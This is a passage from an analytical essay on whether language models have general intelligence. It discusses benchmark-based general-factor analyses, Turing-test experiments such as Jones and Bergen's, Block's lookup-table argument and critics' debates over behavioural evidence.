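Converting proofs may be the task closest to success, since Astra wrote a computer-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof, but one long proof is not enough. A test suggested in a footnote to the bet uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requires a system to succeed on every one. A system with a 95 per cent chance of success on each paper would pass only about 36 per cent of the time. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is also somewhat relevant to the video-game task, but those games are much smaller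 than most games people buy.

### Astra's results on other proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the many tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. These include the Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Employment Test, in which it must do jobs that people are paid for. Another, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, automatically generates interactive environments and adapts them to the test-taker's ability and speed.

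The comparison has large gaps. The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. It also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The comparison can't show how broad Astra's ability is, because the missing results can't be counted as passes or failures.

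OpenAI's published scores for Astra vary widely. Astra got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark; 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of work. Each percentage depends on how hard the benchmark's makers set the questions, so these scores do not show that Astra is better at mathematics than at automating work. Easier work tasks and harder mathematics questions could reverse the order. Comparing the abilities would require scores from people on the same tasks.

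The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof and Astra checked it, so the discovery is not evidence of Astra's breadth.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the word "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test". If he is right, the evidence for breadth will always consist of many results, and someone will have to judge whether they reflect one general ability. Psychologists have faced the same problem with people for more than a century.

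### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explains this. Later researchers repeatedly found the same pattern in different populations and with different tests. Krakauer reports that a single statistical dimension, the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. It predicts results at school and at work, and the general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

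Researchers still disagree about what causes the pattern. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested that it reflects the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests could correlate without a central ability if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with the other tests. A later theory is that abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more facts, which make reading easier.

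A general factor is a pattern in test scores, and a general ability is one possible cause of that pattern. Krakauer calls the factor "psychometric *g*" and the ability "psychological *g*". The distinction matters at least as much for language models as for people.

### Calculating the general factor

Principal component analysis is a common way to find a general factor. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. It then rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how much the models' scores differ. Eight rescaled tests therefore have a total variance of 8.

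The analysis then combines each model's eight scores into one by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variance. Within that limit, the analysis finds the weights that make the combined scores vary as much as possible between models. This combination is the first component, and its variance is called its eigenvalue. Dividing the eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the share of the total variance that the component explains.

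Krakauer found that eight common benchmarks had 28 correlations between pairs, all positive and with a mean of 0.82. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every pair correlated at exactly 0.82. All eight tests would then have the same weight, 1/√8, and the eigenvalue would be

(8 × 1 + 56 × 0.82) / 8 = 1 + 7 × 0.82 = 6.74.

The 8 is for the tests' own variances, and the 56 is for each test's correlations with the seven others. The first component would explain 6.74/8, or about 84 per cent, of the variance. The other seven would have eigenvalues of 0.18 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, every component would have an eigenvalue of 1 and explain 12.5 per cent.

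You could therefore predict a model's score on each of the eight tests quite accurately from its combined score, but you would still not know why the scores are correlated.

### General factors among language models

Ilić and Gignac published the larger of two such analyses in 2024. As Krakauer describes it, they analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks into four broad abilities, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They argued that the results justify speaking of a model's "achievement" but not of its intelligence. They thought the scores mostly reflected acquired knowledge, and found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

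Schools make a similar distinction between what pupils have learned and how quickly they learn. A pupil with three years of private lessons may get better marks in every subject than a quicker pupil who had none. The lessons would produce a general factor in the marks, although they might not have made the pupil any quicker to learn. Language models have all had enormous amounts of training, some much more than others. The distinction is close to Chollet's objection that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence.

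Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers had not tested every model on every benchmark, so 58 per cent of the cells in his table are empty. His main analysis used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and the 19 models with scores on all five. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance in these scores.

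The size of a general factor depends heavily on who takes the tests, so a higher figure for language models than the 40 to 60 per cent found in people does not mean that the models have more general intelligence. If a school gave spelling, arithmetic and geography tests to everyone from age five to eighteen, the older pupils would do better on all three, and age alone would produce a very large general factor. A class of twelve-year-olds would produce a much smaller one. Krakauer's sample resembles the whole school, because its 19 models range from Llama 2, which is weak by 2025 standards, to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1.

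He checked the effect of time by estimating how fast scores rose on each benchmark and subtracting that trend. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed the trend, all the correlations were still positive, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others. This suggests that the factor measures more than progress over time, but it could still reflect model size or cost, because companies release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones usually do better at everything.

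The combined score is also easy to misread. Krakauer converts it to a scale on which Llama 2 scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58, and o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 score 100. A score of 100 means that a model did best in the sample, not that it has complete general intelligence. Adding a better model would lower the others' scores.

### The fall from 92 to 64 per cent

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, without the graduate-level science test.

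| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The general factor was strongest when developers improved their models mostly by making them larger, and weakest after reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Krakauer attributes this to the newer models specialising. Enlarging a model had raised scores on all the tests together, whereas training in long written reasoning helped most with difficult mathematics and science and less with recalling facts. This explanation makes sense, since extra time to think helps someone solve an equation more than remember a capital city.

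The evidence for it is weak, however, because the last period contains only four models. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average. For eight models, it would explain a little under half. The 92 per cent in the second period is therefore far more than chance would produce, but the 64 per cent in the last period is close to it. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm the change statistically.

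High scores may also explain part of the fall in correlations. When all the leading models get more than 90 per cent on a benchmark, the differences between them are small and depend on a few odd or faulty questions. The benchmark's correlations with other tests then drop, even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, without dividing them into periods, the first component on the four benchmarks stayed above 90 per cent and ended at 93.3. The specialisation he describes therefore appears only when one compares models from the same period. It is small compared with the gap between a weak early model and a strong late one.

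He looked for more specific abilities by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were now negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he reads this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But removing the component makes most of these correlations negative anyway, because a model that is then above its own average on one test must be below it on others. For five tests with equal weights and equal remaining variance, the mean correlation has to be −0.25, almost exactly what he found.

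Competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming had a correlation of 0.53, but school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a correlation of −0.80. This suggests that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate abilities. However, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Both periods had only a handful of models, so it is hard to say whether the abilities became less related or the estimate was unstable.

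### A general factor without a general ability

Thomson's explanation fits the language-model results just as well as a single ability does. Suppose that models have 1,000 skills, and that a model's strength in each skill is independent of its strength in the others. Each test uses 820 of the skills, chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about 672 skills, which is 82 per cent of 820, and if all the skills matter equally, the scores will correlate at 0.82. Eight such tests will produce a first component that explains 84 per cent of the variance, as in the worked example. This imaginary case involves no general ability, but it predicts the same results as a single ability would, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1.

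The example is a problem only for those who say that one ability produces the successes. It doesn't challenge a definition of general intelligence as breadth and depth, because a model that did well on all these tests would have to be good at most of the thousand skills, which is a kind of generality.

Correlations between tests can also have causes outside the models. Newer and more expensive smartphones, for example, tend to have better cameras, faster processors and brighter screens, so comparing many phones on these features would yield a strong general factor. The features improve together because companies with more money and more recent technology improve all of them, not because a phone has one general ability behind them all.

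Language models have several such causes in common. Developers with more money can afford larger models, more text and longer training, all of which raise scores on all kinds of tasks. Models train on much of the same web text, so one that has learned more from it will do better in many subjects. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and work to improve their scores on those. Krakauer points out that human test-takers, unlike models, are not designed to beat the previous generation on the same tests.

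These causes do not rule out a general ability. A larger model might do better at everything because it has one better way of reasoning or because it has room for more separate skills, and both would produce the same correlations. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a model intensively on one kind of task and see what else improves. If a general ability produced the scores, strengthening it through mathematics should also improve legal reasoning or journey planning. Olmo 3's narrow gains from training on the reasoning benchmark MuSR are some evidence for separate skills, but researchers would need to compare many more pairs of tasks. They can also look inside a model for mechanisms that different tasks share.

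### Differences between models and the structure of one model

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, but the claim about general intelligence concerns what goes on in one model. A single model's results aren't enough to calculate a correlation between tests, because it has only one score on each.

An ability that every model has to the same degree contributes nothing to a general factor, however important it is. Nearly every secondary school subject requires reading, but if all the pupils in a class read equally well, reading will explain none of the differences in their marks. Similarly, if every leading model had the same general ability, their scores would differ only in details, and the general factor could be weak or absent. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no variance to analyse and therefore no general factor, however broadly capable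 the models were.

The reverse can happen too. The phones had a strong general factor, but no common ability inside any of them.

This undermines Krakauer's proposal that claims about approaching AGI should be based on how the correlations between benchmarks change over time, with a single component coming to account for performance across tasks. Even if the fall from 92 to 64 per cent is real, it would not mean that o1 was less general than GPT-4. o1 could have been better at all four tests, by a wider margin at some than at others. The earlier figure of 92 per cent also did not show that GPT-4 relied on a single ability. These analyses do show that someone who knows a model's scores on a few of these benchmarks can make a good guess at its scores on similar ones, at least for models like those in the sample.

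A model's score on one test is a less reliable guide to its score on another when the tests are of different kinds. In Krakauer's data, a programming benchmark and a difficult knowledge benchmark had a correlation of only 0.04, though few models had taken both. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that models with higher scores on the early ARC-AGI benchmarks did not necessarily do better on LMArena, a site where people choose between models' answers. A good score on a supposed intelligence test is therefore a poor guide to which model people will like. This doesn't prove that LMArena requires a different intellectual ability, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

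### Uneven ability

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has observed that the best models solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems", according to R&D World. People's abilities are uneven too, but in more familiar ways. We can assume that a colleague who can solve Olympiad problems can also add two numbers, but GPT-4 could solve Olympiad problems and still sometimes failed at addition.

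Critics take a model's failures on easy tasks, when it succeeds at harder ones, as evidence that its successes have no common source. If one ability were responsible for success on both, they argue, a model that can do the hard task should also be able to do the easy one. This argument has some force, but only if the easy task requires no additional skill, such as reading individual letters.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call such a mixture of abilities "strange intelligence". It combines superhuman performance in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. They reject the idea that general intelligence is a single quantity that systems have more or less of. On their view, a silly mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and an excellent score on one kind of test does not show that it will do well on others.

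Goldfeder and colleagues question the use of human abilities as the standard, arguing that human intelligence is specialised. People easily recognise faces and follow conversations, yet most struggle to multiply two four-digit numbers without paper. If a species of calculating machines listed the basic abilities, they would include mental multiplication, and human abilities would look uneven. A model that does worse than people on some tasks may therefore be less humanlike but no less general.

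This is right about generality in the abstract, but it does not help defend the claim that models have reached *human-level* general intelligence. That claim makes human abilities the standard, so a weakness in something that people do easily counts against it. The point helps more with the weaker claims, which require a model to have broad abilities without requiring its strengths to match those of people.

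### Measuring breadth without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality directly instead of searching for an underlying intelligence. They separate three assumptions that often go together when people test models: generality, that a system should do well across many tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence; and realism, that intelligence is a real property of the system which explains its success. They accept generality and reject the other two.

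In their illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports. Another assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and that robot fails at polo. The third tries to build "athletic intelligence" into a robot and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a common ability, but it leaves open whether a common ability is possible, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the demands conflict. If all three sports rewarded balance and quick reactions, the third engineer might do very well.

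They define a model's generality, to begin with, as its expected performance over an environment of tasks:

E(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q.

Here f(t) is the model's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task. The formula resembles Legg and Hutter's, except that Q replaces their fixed weighting toward simple environments. Someone has to choose Q, and a law firm and a primary school would choose differently. They could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of two models is more general.

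An average also doesn't show which tasks a model fails, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, based on earlier work by Hernández-Orallo. They arrange the tasks by difficulty, plot the model's success at each level, and calculate how widely its successes are spread over the levels. They define generality in this second sense as 1 divided by the spread. The value is high for a model that succeeds at the easier tasks and fails the harder ones, and low for a model that succeeds at some hard tasks but fails easy ones.

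Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty. Model A solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, while model B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50 per cent. By the paper's formula, A's spread is about 3.2 and B's is about 6.4, so A is twice as general. The formula captures what bothers people about uneven models, since B might fail at any task, while users of A know which tasks to trust it with.

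The second measure misleads when the models' averages differ. A model that solved every task at all ten levels would have a spread of about 9.1 and would count as less general than either A or B. A model that could do only the easiest tasks would have a spread of zero and would count as infinitely general. The measure makes sense only for comparing models with about the same average, or as a supplement to the average.

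Whether a model's success looks general also depends on how one ranks the tasks by difficulty. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources needed to solve a task, but these depend on who is solving it. Adding up a thousand numbers takes a person an hour and a computer program almost no time, while recognising a friend across the street was for decades easy for people and hard for computers. On a human scale of difficulty, today's models look jagged, failing some easy tasks while solving harder ones. A tester who instead ranked the tasks by how often a particular model failed them would get a smooth curve for that model, and could do the same for any other model.

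## Whether outputs can reveal the ability behind them

Even if a model does well on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, we can still ask what produces its good answers. Those who argue that models have general intelligence reply that we judge one another's intelligence every day without examining anyone's brain. If a new colleague explains a joke, plans a journey and notices her own mistake, we conclude that she is intelligent. Critics think this conclusion depends on background knowledge that we have about people but lack about models.

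### Turing's game and the argument from fairness

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In a 1950 paper he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls that Turing likened the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a pupil has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the interrogator asks the writer of a sonnet about a summer's day whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan. Someone who had only memorised the poem probably wouldn't have that answer ready.

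Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks built on Turing's idea in their Nature comment of February 2026. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, not by looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues think we should judge artificial systems the same way, and that anyone who does will find that current models have general intelligence.

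This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the available evidence. If a solicitor drafts sound contracts, explains them to clients and finds errors in other people's, the best explanation is that she understands contract law. Chen and colleagues reason similarly from models' answers in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.

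Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models meet the first two tiers, and they don't insist on the third because very few people meet it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced seven months later, is a candidate for the third tier, though only in mathematics.

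For people, success in a higher tier is good evidence of the abilities below it. Someone with an olympiad medal can almost certainly hold a conversation and add two numbers. But a model's success in the expert tier doesn't guarantee everything below it, as GPT-4's mistakes in addition showed. The blog post *Turing cycles* similarly objects that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", and that the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

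Chen concludes that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current models have it too. The comment assumes that humans do have it and sets aside the view that nobody does. Kenny Easwaran, replying on Daily Nous, considers this the important step and isn't convinced that Turing would have taken it.

### Bodies, goals and slow learning

Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability to move is separate from general intelligence, and that critics who require a body hold only AI to this human-centred standard.

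Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed a problem with this answer. Chen and colleagues start by defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling one's movements is one of those tasks, the radio alien is intelligent but doesn't meet their definition. They could reply that "almost all" allows for this exception, but then they would need a reason to allow this one and not another.

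Will Conner, on the same page, argues that many people want a body for the feedback it provides, because a general intelligence should act, see what happens and adapt. Hawking did that all his life. This version of the objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on arms or legs, but testers can also check from outside whether a system adapts to feedback. GPT-6 Astra learned from such feedback very efficiently in the ARC-AGI-3 games, seven months after the comment appeared. The games are much simpler than most human surroundings, but a model that gets feedback through software is no longer the purely passive system Conner had in mind.

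Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted as people do, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, which we would still call intelligent. Conner replies that *general* intelligence might require autonomy if it includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. The Oracle does show that a system can be very intelligent without setting its own goals. Whether its intelligence is general depends on whether deciding what to do counts as one of the tasks it must handle.

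Their answer on learning is the weakest of the three. Models need vast amounts of text to learn concepts, while children need only a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but Chen and colleagues are treating intelligence as the skill one ends up with, and Chollet denies that it is.

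### GPT-4.5 in a five-minute Turing test

For the lowest tier, defenders can cite an experiment. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not his UC San Diego colleague Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment.) In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

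| System | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | detailed persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | detailed persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | none | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 21% |

If interrogators couldn't tell a system from a person, they would pick the system as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. This test was harder to pass than the one in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where each participant met only one partner and had nobody to compare it with. In that study, GPT-4 passed as human 54 per cent of the time, and real people 67 per cent.

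The 2025 result is strong evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat, but weak evidence about its intelligence. The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, rarely writes more than a few words and doesn't claim to know much about the world. The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score, but they can hardly have made it more intelligent. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA only matches keywords. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

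In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something an AI should know was one of the more reliable signs of being the human, so a system could lose by being too capable. Jones and Bergen therefore call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They add that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the interrogator.

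Rapaport uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Most of the interrogators were friendly. The most successful ones said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried to make it drop its instructions. A longer test with expert interrogators might therefore have turned out differently. But Chen and colleagues don't need the imitation game to support the claim that models can converse adequately, since anyone can check that by talking to one.

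### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any Turing test of a fixed length but have no intelligence. He meant it as a counterexample to the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

1. Take every conversation that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and nobody types infinitely fast, so the list is finite, though enormous.
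2. Have a large team of programmers keep only the conversations in which the second party's replies make sense. They might choose replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
3. Store these conversations in the machine.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
5. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

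Block imagines a machine that always has a sensible reply but only matches strings of letters. If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Two systems could therefore behave identically in every possible conversation, even though only one is intelligent. Intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

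Block uses a chess example to show that he isn't giving "intelligent" a new meaning. A man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves into the game against the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Every move Jones makes is excellent, but anyone who learns of his method stops admiring his chess.

Block also does not require intelligent beings to work as we do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose minds process information quite differently. For Block, refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out only some ways of producing behaviour.

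A machine that answers from a table of stored conversations is a problem for anyone who defines general intelligence purely by what a system can do. Morris and colleagues exclude processes from their definition, so a sufficiently large table would qualify for as long as its stored conversations lasted. On Chollet's account it shouldn't qualify, because it never acquires a skill.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes that the table is obviously unintelligent. He supposes that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. A computer could then convert the program into a table by working out all its replies in advance. If the original program had thoughts, McDermott sees no good reason to be sure that the converted one has none. This weakens the comparison with a toaster for tables made this way. However, Block needs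 only one clear case of an unintelligent table, and a table that a team of people wrote by hand still looks like one.

### Whether the size of the table matters

No such table could exist, because it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. In one of the objections he answers, Block supposes that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's test would use about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Just six sentences would give 10⁹⁰ strings, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. McDermott, who allows longer messages, estimates that the table would need about 10^17,500 branching points.

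Block replies that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build his counterexample. He is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a single imaginable counterexample defeats such a claim. The same reply doesn't work against someone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A suspect's fingerprints on a safe are evidence that the suspect touched it, even though it is logically possible that something else made the marks.

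*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses this difference to reconcile the philosophers' view that the test is hopelessly flawed with the strong feeling that a machine that passed it would have shown something. In his 2006 summary of the argument, Shieber proposes asking for statistical instead of logical proof, on modest assumptions about what can physically exist. He considers this change too slight to matter in practice. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014) works out the longest conversation a memorising machine could sustain, given the size of its store and how densely it can hold information. Memorisation can't explain a conversation longer than that.

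Language models are far too small to be tables of this kind. A model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers would have only one for every thousand of Block's 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, so it couldn't store a reply even to every possible opening remark. It has to work out most of its replies by a method that needs less storage.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, thinks that this misses the purpose of the example. The table "was making a conceptual point", he writes in the discussion on Daily Nous. Knowing that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour leaves open how large or complicated such a system must be. In his view, language models now show that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs doesn't have to be bigger than the universe.

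Maudlin is right that the table's physical size doesn't affect the conceptual point. The table refutes Chen and colleagues' opening definition, if they mean it strictly. But Maudlin's last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. The table can't support that step, because we know the table is unintelligent only from how it works, and a model works differently. A serious rival explanation of a model's outputs must involve a mechanism that would fit inside the model and still produce the answers we see.

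Smaller mechanisms could pass easier tests. Block suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, if the machine only has to do as well as most people would. ELIZA, a very simple program, fooled interrogators in 23 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Stored replies and tricks become less effective as tests get longer and more varied. The templates that made GPT-3.5 fail Ullman's altered stories are a more realistic rival explanation than Block's table, and testers can detect them.

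Anyone who appeals to size concedes a point to Block. He discusses a proposal that intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies, provided that the system avoids an exponentially growing search, and he answers that anyone who adds this condition is no longer judging by behaviour alone. A defender of the models can accept that, since an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know. But the defender must then allow critics to use what they know about how models work and where they came from.

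### Knowing how a system was made

Maudlin's second argument is that it isn't biased to draw different conclusions from the same words when they come from a person and when they come from a computer. When a person converses intelligently, we already know that a human brain is producing the words, without help from a phone. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and we attribute it to others when we have good reason to think that they are doing something similar. We have no such background knowledge about a computer.

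He compares this with judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a tree. A glance is enough in a grocer's shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit and that this might be one of their products.

Suppose every real apple and 90 per cent of wax apples look real at a glance. In a grocer's shop where one apple in 10,000 is wax, an apple that looks real almost certainly is. In a theatre's props room where half the apples are wax, an apple that looks real has only about a 53 per cent chance of being real. The same evidence justifies different conclusions because wax apples are much more common in the props room.

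This defeats the simple argument from fairness. Judging people and models by the same standard means weighing all the evidence about each, including how they came about. Chen and colleagues are right that we don't examine anyone's neurons before crediting them with intelligence, but we can skip this because we already know so much about people.

Some tests from outside can still be useful despite Maudlin's argument. In the props room, biting an apple will show whether it is real or wax, because nobody makes wax that tastes like apple. We need a similar test for models, a task that a system without intelligence would fail even if it were made to resemble an intelligent one.

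Background knowledge therefore affects the three tiers to different degrees. It matters most for conversation, because developers trained the models on an immense amount of human conversation and then rewarded the replies that people liked. We should expect such training to produce pleasant, sensible chat whether or not the model has much ability. For exams and professional problems, the training text may contain similar questions, so testers need new and altered tasks. Background knowledge matters least for a correct proof of an open problem, because there was no proof to imitate. But polished imitation is hardest to detect in the practical and creative tasks that would show breadth.

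Some of the facts Maudlin lists also matter more than others. He mentions that AI systems aren't organic, didn't grow up and never went to school. But he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved rather than been built by engineers. So the material can't be what counts. Human text seems to be the most important difference, since it gives models a way to sound intelligent that the alien lacks. If a model had learned only from video of the natural world, then picked up English in a few weeks of conversation, knowing its origins would weaken the evidence from its answers much less.

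Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a system unlike us could ever perform so well that he would call it intelligent on its performance alone. "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not," he replied, citing the lookup table. This goes further than his argument allows, because the table shows only that outputs can't *prove* intelligence. On his own account of inference to the best explanation, outputs could still make intelligence by far the most likely explanation when combined with what we know about a model's size and training.

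We also risk counting our knowledge of how models work twice, once because it suggests a rival explanation for their answers and again because it makes the process seem less mysterious. In 1948, Turing observed that when we can explain and predict what something does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence", so one person may call a thing intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, may not. A complete account of the brain would make people look mechanical too. Knowledge of how models work should therefore lower our estimate of their intelligence only when it points to a specific rival explanation for their answers.

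### Pigeons and news sites

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes, so producing the right output doesn't imply having the same mental abilities.

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use this as one of their examples and point out that it doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained task.

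The pigeons are a good warning against generalising from one kind of success, even when the test items are new, but they are a weaker objection to an argument from breadth. A pigeon's behaviour shows its limits as soon as the task changes. We can learn that it can't explain a joke about one of the photographs or suggest a better camera angle without examining its brain. Chen and colleagues rely on the many different things models do, so a closer comparison would be an animal that also passed most of these further tests.

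The other example, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), compares models with people directly. The researchers collected the homepages of 7,715 English-language news sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had labelled half of the sites reliable and half unreliable. The researchers asked models to classify each site without examples or a definition of reliability, and studied the models' justifications as well as their verdicts.

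Quattrociocchi, an author of the study, and his colleagues report that models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence about a controversial source was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, and mentioned the lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give a confident verdict anyway, even when the material included warnings about uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues conclude that agreement in the outputs hid a large difference in how people and models judge.

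The study supports the narrower conclusion that agreement in the final verdicts hid the difference, which the researchers found in the models' stated confidence and reasons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical research by Gu and colleagues, in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing. If a model still gives the right diagnosis without a scan, it can't have been getting it from the scan, and anyone can check this by removing the scan and reading the answer. Both studies support looking at more of a model's behaviour, under more conditions, than a score records.

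A model's stated reasons are the least trustworthy part of this evidence. Rapaport warns that a model's explanation of its own answer may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, like the stories some split-brain patients tell to explain their odd behaviour. So the criteria a model lists for judging a news site may not be the ones it used. A tester can measure overconfidence without trusting the model's account of itself, by comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

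A process can also differ from ours without being worse, as Block's Martians show. The difference over news sites counts against the models because good judgement requires noticing when there is too little evidence. A commenter on Daily Nous made a similar point about false answers. Chen and colleagues reply to complaints about such answers by noting that people have false memories and biases too, but a philosophy professor can usually describe roughly the limits of her knowledge. If models can't, they lack an ability that people have. This is still a difference of degree, since many people are also overconfident.

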